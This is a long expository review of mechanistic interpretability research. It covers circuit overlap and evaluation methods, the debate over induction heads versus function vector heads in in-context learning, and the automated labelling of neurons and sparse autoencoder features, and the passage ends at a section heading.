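To check that their test could detect specialisation, the researchers built a case where they knew it existed. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and the other meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". Six learned both rules, and separate ablations indicated that they relied on attention heads for the first and MLP layers for the second. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

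### Whole components or single connections

Part of the disagreement over circuits comes from how researchers run them. Suppose an attention head has fifty outgoing edges and a search selects one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal activation on that edge only, while source-level evaluation keeps it on all fifty because the head is in the circuit.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran only the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation. The difference was biggest in the largest model, where the common edges alone could do very little. Someone who used only the source-level score would think this small set was nearly a complete circuit.

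They recommend edge-level scores for any comparison of circuits. But the size and even the direction of the difference may depend on the task, since Miller and colleagues got the opposite result for the indirect-object circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare the band-specific edges to spandrels, which are by-products that look like adaptations. Many edges are nearly interchangeable, so small differences in the prompts can change which ones ACDC keeps and which it deletes. Consistent with this, 87% to 93% of band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three searches, and most ranked near or below the cutoff for inclusion on a separate measure of importance.

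An edge's place in the circuit is a by-product of how the researchers searched. The edge itself is a real connection that helps with the task, and these experiments don't test why training produced it.

### Uncorrelated or interchangeable?

Mahale knew of phantom specialization and tested for it. If different circuits are versions of one mechanism, they should get the same examples right. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

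$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. The kappa was 0.015 for the circuits found by Mahale, who concludes that they are functionally uncorrelated.

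This may be consistent with the high agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between their circuits, which agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their kappa may therefore also have been close to zero.

A kappa near zero is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. If both circuits are right 95% of the time, it shows only that their few mistakes fall on different examples, which could happen if the two searches each missed a few different edges of the same mechanism. Circuits that are right only 51% of the time capture too little of any mechanism for a useful comparison.

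The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. A circuit for common words that also works on rare words isn't specialised by frequency, but it could still copy words by a different method from another circuit. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, would both pass a test on adding new pairs of numbers. The experiment with two cues doesn't show whether circuits use different methods for the same task, because its two rules have different right answers, so a circuit for one will fail on the other.

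Bayat Makou and colleagues do have more direct evidence that the model treats all the words alike. When they swapped activations at the last position between prompts from different bands, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, as it did within a band. The edges common to all conditions also included a disproportionate number of the heads that earlier researchers had linked to copying. These results make a single mechanism likely for this task, but the researchers leave open whether a model also contains several independent pathways, which would fit their results too.

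The search methods may explain some of the remaining difference. Mahale used methods that estimate each edge's importance separately and keep the highest-ranked edges, which can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used a method of this kind to find circuits the same size as ACDC's, those circuits were right on only 2% to 15% of examples in the four larger models.

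So the two sets of results conflict much less than their conclusions do. Both show that a difference in edges is poor evidence of a difference in mechanism. It is still unknown whether the accurate circuits in Mahale's collection share a mechanism, because a low kappa isn't enough to tell and the transfer tests covered other tasks and models. One could find out by checking whether a majority vote among only the accurate circuits yields a working core. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

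### Two perfect circuits with 96 edges in common

Poor accuracy can't explain the results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for circuits, which they call sheaves, that perform a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. When either circuit was removed, the rest of the model chose the right name about 46% of the time.

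Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches and found that only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. They take this as evidence that no common core exists. But each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, and 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. With only those 11 edges, the model also got more than 90% of examples right, as one would expect of a core.

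They narrowed the 11 edges down to three, which were right 86.7% of the time. These form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is the copy-suppressing head, so it is surprising to find it in a circuit that gives the right answer. It may help because its query and key inputs are set to zero. Its attention then can't depend on the words, so it probably attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower the score for "John", which appears twice, more than the score for "Mary", which appears once. If so, the three edges solve the task differently from the full model, where this head attends mainly to "Mary".

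Removing any one of the three edges from the full model barely affected its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. New searches that excluded all three edges never reached 80% accuracy on the whole task. They succeeded when run separately for each order of the names, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no edge is indispensable. But the task is much easier with only one order. If "Mary" always comes first, a circuit can succeed by choosing whichever name comes first, without detecting which name is repeated.

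The number of different circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair overlapped by 6% when circuits had to choose the right name, but by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Choosing between two names is an easy test that many parts of a language model can pass.

Chen and colleagues also prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist if the edges' contributions to the final scores approximately add up. If each contribution is small, many different sets of edges will have nearly the same total, just as 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 all make 7. The totals needn't match exactly, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one. Assuming that contributions add up is reasonable for small changes to a model, but harder to accept when isolating a circuit means removing more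 than 95% of the edges.

### The same heads in retrained models

A circuit also depends on the training run. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model from different random starting weights, 50 times each for most designs and 5 times for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each attention head in one model to the head in the same layer of another model that attended to the most similar places. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches, where 1 means identical attention.

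Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. Some of this pattern may come from how the score works, because heads in the early and late layers resembled one another more, which made good matches easier to find. The score also compares only where heads attend, and two heads can attend to the same word but do different things with it.

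Training with AdamW, a version of the usual procedure with a different form of weight decay, made heads more stable in the deeper models without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which all components add their outputs, was more similar across models than the heads were. They measured its similarity differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that different heads can combine to produce similar information.

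These experiments are relevant to selected function. If a head with a certain role appears in every training run, the role is less likely to be an accident of the starting weights. If it appears in only some runs, training may still have kept it because it was useful, but other arrangements must have worked about as well. Explaining why training produced it would then require referring to that model's training history.

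### When two circuits share an interpretation

If different edges can carry out the same algorithm, researchers need a way to recognise the algorithm without comparing edges. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test uses a sample of these networks because nobody can list them all, and it doesn't require anyone to say what the algorithm is.

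The researchers make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model, after allowing for a linear transformation. If q is the proportion of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

$$1-|2q-1|$$

If the two models use the same algorithm, neither should be consistently closer, so q should be near 0.5 and the score near 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, q is 1 and the score is 0.

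They first tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they had written to judge whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show that two algorithms are related but not identical.

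On the indirect-object task, pairs of models from the same family scored an average of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families, but it isn't fully independent of that research, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter. If a model has several circuits with little overlap, altering everything outside one of them damages the others, so the result may depend on which circuit the researchers started from.

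Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, compare written descriptions of circuits instead. One kind of description records what each component contributes and which kinds of words it acts on. For the other, a program learns logical rules about the circuit's layout from examples. Researchers can then check whether one circuit's rules are a special case of another's, even if the models differ in size. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the descriptions distinguish between tasks in which attention heads copy information and tasks in which MLP layers bind pieces of information together. Researchers can use these descriptions to test a claim that two circuits are the same, but the answer still depends on which properties the descriptions record.

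## Induction heads and the claim that they exist for in-context learning

GPT-2 small's name circuit includes four induction heads, which help signal that a name has appeared before. Induction heads also appear in other models and contribute to other tasks. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers and found induction heads in every one with more than one layer. Since these heads form so reliably, it makes sense to ask why training produces them. Olsson and colleagues suggested that they are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text it is given without any change to its weights. Researchers have since tested this by ablating heads in trained models and by changing how models are trained.

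### Continuing a repeated sequence

If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the logit for "Dursley". In general, it continues "A B … A" with "B".

The head has to attend to the word that came after the first "Mrs". But that word is "Dursley", and nothing about "Dursley" on its own shows what came before it. A head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information:

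1. At every position, a previous token head copies the word just before. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information "preceded by Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query amounts to "preceded by Mrs".
3. The key at "Dursley" matches this query, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its logit.

None of this depends on which words A and B are, so it works even on nonsense. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by running a model on a random sequence of s words (or pieces of words) repeated twice. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the right place:

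$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{\,s+i\,\to\,i+1}$$

Here A is the attention from word i of the second copy to word i + 1 of the first. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the logit of the word it attends to. This definition covers what a head does on random text but doesn't specify what else it does.

### Six arguments for a larger claim

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis was that induction heads, including inexact ones that match similar words instead of identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and rated each of their six arguments. These are the ratings for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

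| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating induction heads removes in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Making induction heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Both appear at the same point in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The weights show how the heads work | Weak | | |
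| Some induction heads also do more abstract things | | | Plausibility |
| Large models resemble small ones | | | Analogy |

When Olsson and colleagues ablated the induction heads in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so their evidence there is mainly the timing. After about 2.5 to 5 billion words of training, the benefit models got from a longer context jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), and induction heads formed in the same window. But they pointed out that something else might cause both. Perhaps models learn during that window to use one layer's output in another, which induction heads and many other mechanisms need.

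To go beyond timing, they changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key for a word with the key for the word before it:

$$k'_j=\sigma k_j+(1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a modified transformer that mixes each token's attention key with the previous token's key, weighted by a learned number σ between 0 and 1. This mixing does the previous token head's job, so a single layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models acquired it earlier. However, the change would also help any other mechanism that needs to know the previous word.

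The argument from abstract behaviour relies on a few examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped sort phrases such as "purple frog" into numbered categories, giving about 65% of its attention to earlier phrases from the right category.

### Two measurements with one name

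Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th word of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. For instance, a model given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should continue with "Cairo".

Induction heads help with the first, because later parts of a text repeat more of what came before. Exact copying gives the wrong answer on the second. The earlier colons were followed by "Athens" and "Beijing", so a head that only copied what followed an earlier colon would promote one of those.

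Other researchers had found heads, called function vector heads, that seem better suited to learning from examples. These heads carry a summary of the task, such as "name the capital". To find them, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt ("Greece: Beijing, China: Athens") so that the examples no longer teach the task, and replace the head's output on that prompt with the average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

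Adding up the average outputs of the best heads gives a function vector, which can replace the examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B with the rule ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding the function vector at 25 times its normal strength raised accuracy to 86%, while adding random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%. When the researchers also ablated the heads that read out the answer, accuracy fell to 13%. The vector therefore specifies which rule to follow, but other heads have to apply it.

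### Ablating one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Someone who ablates many induction heads will therefore remove some function vector heads by accident.

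To prevent this, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. They ablated up to 20% of each model's heads and tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy only slightly, about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced it sharply, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

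The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function vector heads did, though less so as models grew. So much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from measuring different things. Another conflict may come from overlap between the two kinds of head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites work by Crosbie and Shutova in which ablating the top induction heads significantly reduced performance on a range of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also saw a drop until they left the function vector heads intact.

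The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads. Researchers select them because they change the answers to tasks like these, but select induction heads by where they attend on random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity, but heads chosen for their effects still have an advantage when the test measures effects.

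Redundancy is another problem, because ablating the highest-scoring induction heads may not remove induction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five recognised induction heads in GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of the model's ability to benefit from repetition. Ablating a group of thirty heads that included those five removed 94.7%, although the additional heads had almost no effect individually. Ablating random groups of thirty removed a median of 1.9%. Still, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations did affect the token-loss difference in larger models, so they must have impaired some computation in those models.

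Researchers agree that induction heads matter for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the models then predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy exact pieces of words from "concept" induction heads that copy whole words by meaning. Ablating the first kind made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The concept heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rely more on induction heads if they reuse their layers or gain extra layers during training.

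### Heads that change jobs

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. None of the heads changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

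They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more spread out. They think this fits less well with their ablations, in which heads that weren't strong induction heads mattered a great deal. But the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores.

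Accuracy on tasks with examples began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector scores rose. This timing is hard to explain if function vector heads alone caused the improvement. Induction heads may have caused the early improvement and lost their importance later.

Even if induction is a stepping stone, that can't be why induction heads form. Training reduces the error on the current examples, so a benefit that appears 15,000 steps later can't influence the earlier updates. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly, so flight doesn't explain why feathers first evolved. If a head's role changes during training, it may have one selected function that explains why it formed and another that explains why training kept it.

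### Why a sudden appearance says little about the cause

To show that the formation of the induction circuit caused in-context learning to develop, researchers have to intervene during training. As Barez and colleagues note, ablating a head in a finished model doesn't show this.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels and then one of the characters again, and the network had to give its label. For a long time the network picked one of the two labels at random, and then its accuracy jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

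To find out why the change was so sudden, the researchers held some activations, from the first step of training, at the values a finished circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest. They call this clamping. They found three parts that have to develop together: copying information from the previous position, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. When the network had to learn only one of these, it improved smoothly.

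A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

The pressure on a is then (1 − abc)·bc. If all three start at 0.01, that is about 0.0001, so a barely grows. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.99, nearly ten thousand times as strong. Each part grows slowly until the others have grown, so there is little visible change for a long time, and then all three grow quickly.

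A sudden jump therefore doesn't need a sudden cause. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly through training, and that the heads still developed when researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window when the heads normally appear. When the jump happens also depends on details of the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal task, the time before the heads emerge grows with the square of the input's length. These results weaken the argument from timing, because two abilities that depend on the same slow-growing part would appear together even if neither caused the other.

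Singh and colleagues' networks also show how ablation can mislead someone who wants to know why a head formed. In the finished network, ablating any one second-layer head other than the strongest had almost no effect, and ablating the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. But when they trained networks with just one second-layer head, learning took longer, so the extra heads had sped up learning in a way that ablating the finished network didn't reveal.

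### Taking away the reward for copying

If induction heads form because they predict repeated text, changing how much repeated text counts in training should change whether they form. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this on a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They identified the words in the training text most closely tied to the induction circuit, mostly words that continued an earlier sequence, and changed how much those words counted towards the loss. They trained four models at each setting.

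When the words counted for nothing in training, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When the words counted double or fourfold, the heads formed sooner and scored higher. Models trained normally usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with the fourfold weight often had three. This is close to ideal evidence for a selected function, because the researchers varied the supposed benefit and the component varied with it. One weakness is that they chose the words by measuring how the model's heads responded to them, and the pattern they used also partly involved word endings.

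In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters, but ignored a model's prediction of a word during training if that word and the one before it had appeared together earlier in the text. After one "Mrs Dursley", for example, the model would get no credit for predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" again. They then tested the models on 34 tasks that require an answer not already in the text, like naming the capital of Egypt. A stricter version of the rule also ignored near-repeats.

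| | Normal training | Repeats ignored | Near-repeats ignored too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training text ignored | 0% | 31.7% | 52.5% |
| Fall in accuracy at repeating random sequences | | 66% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The model that ignored repeats during training was much worse at copying than the normal model, but about as good at the tasks that don't involve copying. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the normal model. It did worse at tasks that involve copying, such as choosing the first of three listed words, where its accuracy was 19.1% compared with the normal model's 94.9%. Training on less text doesn't explain the worse copying. After 5,000 steps, a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen words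 could repeat sequences with 93.5% accuracy, close to the normal model's 93.7%. The model that ignored repeats had an accuracy of 13.3%.

When the right answer isn't among the examples, copying from them is always a mistake, so a model that copies less has an advantage. The 22.1% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model had become better at learning tasks. The stricter version is harder to interpret. Its accuracy was lower on both measures, which could mean that the tasks need some copying ability, or just that the model had lost more than half of its training signal.

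Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the token-loss difference. Across all words, it rose suddenly in the normal model but got worse over training in the model that ignored repeats. On words that copying can't predict, it didn't rise suddenly in either model. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to have been mostly in copying. Their claim holds up fairly well for in-context learning as they measured it, but their measure provides little evidence about learning new tasks from examples.

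On this evidence, the selected function of induction heads is to predict repeated text, and learning a task from examples is at most a further use.

### What the suppressed models still contain

Şahin and colleagues weakened induction heads without eliminating them. They suspect that some of the remaining prefix matching is a by-product, which would make it a spandrel. Previous token heads are useful for reasons unrelated to copying, such as joining the pieces of a word, and random starting weights may give some later heads a slight tendency to match. When the researchers patched the output of a layer containing a previous token head into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

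But their training method can still reward prefix matching. The loss counts only predictions where the next word has not followed the current word before, so repeating an earlier continuation is always wrong. A head that found the earlier "Dursley" and lowered its logit would reduce the loss. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the word to be copied, compared with two in the normal model. The method therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it, and some of these heads may have formed because they suppress it.

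Function vector heads still developed in the model that ignored repeats and still mattered for its accuracy, so they don't seem to need the usual burst of strong induction heads as a stepping stone. They might still need earlier heads that match prefixes, whether those heads raise or lower the logit of the word they find. Researchers could test this by clamping the matching step throughout training, as Singh and colleagues did in their small networks, so that no head could attend to the earlier continuation.

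The results also come from fairly small models. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters and in two further training runs, but accuracy was very low on some tasks, averaging 4% to 6% on translation. An ability that appears only in larger models might depend on induction heads in a way these experiments couldn't detect.

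## Written labels for neurons and features

Names such as "induction head" and "name mover" came from studies of a few components at a time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such work typically takes several researchers a lot of time. GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 neurons, so researchers who want to describe every part of a model have a language model write a label for each part. A label is a phrase or sentence such as "years" or "informal French".

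### Writing a label and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, set the pattern in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and keep the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show a language model these passages, with the activations, and ask what they have in common. The answer is the label.
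3. Give a language model only the label and have it predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Predicting every activation is expensive, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out. Later researchers devised cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model acting as judge reads the label and says which passages should activate the neuron. In fuzzing, some words in each passage carry marks, and the judge says whether those are the words that activate it. The score can then be the proportion of correct answers, as in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025):

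$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m=y_m]$$

Here M is the number of passages, y is 1 if passage m activates the neuron and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷ is the judge's answer.

A high score can hide serious errors. Suppose a neuron has the label "years", and we check it on 1,000 ordinary passages:

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a year | 60 | 40 |
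| Passage doesn't mention a year | 20 | 880 |

Precision is the share of passages with a year that activate the neuron, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Recall is the share of activating passages that mention a year, 60 out of 80, or 75%. The label is correct for 94% of the passages, but so few passages activate the neuron that the label "never active" would be correct for 92%.

To avoid this problem, researchers usually test equal numbers of activating and silent passages. With 50 of each, chosen at random from the table, the label "years" would classify about 85% of the passages correctly. But its precision would appear to be about 95%, because only about two of the 50 silent passages would mention a year. If the neuron responds only to years in the twentieth century, this test will rarely include a passage, such as the one about 1848, that would show the label is too broad.

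In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues looked for both kinds of error. They took a label to mean that the neuron is active on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. By that standard, even the most confident GPT-4 labels had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether these carried the labelled concept to the model's output, and found little or no effect. They questioned whether single neurons are the right thing to label, and whether ordinary language is precise enough to label them.

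### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The choice of text affects a label before anyone scores it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several datasets for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. The researchers attributed this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences.

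Suppose a neuron responds a little to money, a little to sport and a little to dates. The sentences that activate it most will be about money in a collection of company reports and about sport in a collection of match reports. Either label would predict the neuron's activity fairly well on new text from the same collection, so an ordinary score wouldn't reveal that the label is incomplete. The remedy is to score the label on a different collection from the one used to write it.

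### What a sparse autoencoder adds

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activations. Each neuron then takes part in representing many properties, which would explain why neurons are hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the directions. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

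$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_j z_j d_j$$

The direction d_j, which has length 1, belongs to feature j, and z_j is how active that feature is. The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. In the simplest design, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

A sparse autoencoder's training loss penalises poor reconstruction and also penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma 2 2B where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers.

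Researchers label features the same way they label neurons, and features tend to score better. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), features scored significantly lower on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the most activating ones, but they still beat the baselines.

An autoencoder's features may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two features incurs an activity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 for a red square. If it has room for a third feature in the direction (1, 1)/√2, it can rebuild the activation from that feature alone, and the penalty falls to √2, about 1.41. Training will favour the third feature. The label "red squares" would describe that feature perfectly, even though the network represents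 only "red" and "square".

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that real features can be combinations of this kind. When they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also found that larger autoencoders contained information that smaller ones missed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that even at a fixed size, the list of features depends on the random starting weights.

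Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. When every direction was equally common, three of the four designs they tested recovered almost none of the directions (one found only 3) but still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the task was possible. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the fourth design recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained 71% of the variance.

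In an easier test, Heap and colleagues used 512 directions in activations of 256 numbers, with about five active at a time, and recovered them almost perfectly when λ was in the right range. How well an autoencoder works therefore depends on how crowded the directions are, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### High scores on random networks

If a high label score is evidence of something the network learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, the same models before training, and copies with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. Some of these copies kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random embedding every time a word occurred.

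Researchers labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

The control suggests that this happens because a random network still gives similar activations to repeated occurrences of the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "papers", and its label was accurate. Other labels were strange. A feature active on the fragment "lat", as in "latimes" and "Dovlatov", was labeled as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives found in various contexts. A feature whose top examples were all "Stark" was labeled as people or entities with authority over something.

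Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. If p_w is the share of the activity that falls on word w, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_w p_w\log p_w$$

which is 0 if the feature is active on only one word. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a good label. Features in the random models stayed close to single words. The average label score missed this difference. The researchers say that their result doesn't show that autoencoders fail to find learned features. An autoencoder may also be describing a random network correctly, since the network really does preserve the identity of words.

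Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The labels for this version's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also worked about as well for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

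This comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than it looks. The directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning because most random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular. More importantly, the encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and in this version it was free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random directions but far from a match. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

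### What a feature does to the output

All these scores test which texts activate the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its effects on later parts of the network. For example, a feature that is active on "Mrs" might raise the logits of surnames. A good label would be "the word Mrs" for what activates it and "predicts a surname" for its effect.

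In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on the texts that activate a feature with labels based on the feature's effect on the model's output. One source for the output labels was the words whose logits the feature's direction raises most, calculated from the model's weights. The other was the words that became more likely when the researchers amplified the feature. Labels based on activating texts often failed to describe the effect of amplifying a feature, and output labels did better. Combining the two gave the best results on both kinds of test. The output labels also helped the researchers find texts that activated "dead" features, which had seemed never to be active.

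An output label read off the weights reflects only a feature's direct effect on the output, so it can miss the role of a feature that works through later components, as the S-Inhibition heads do. Amplifying the feature captures these indirect effects, but it may also push the model into a state that ordinary text never produces.

### The dead salmon

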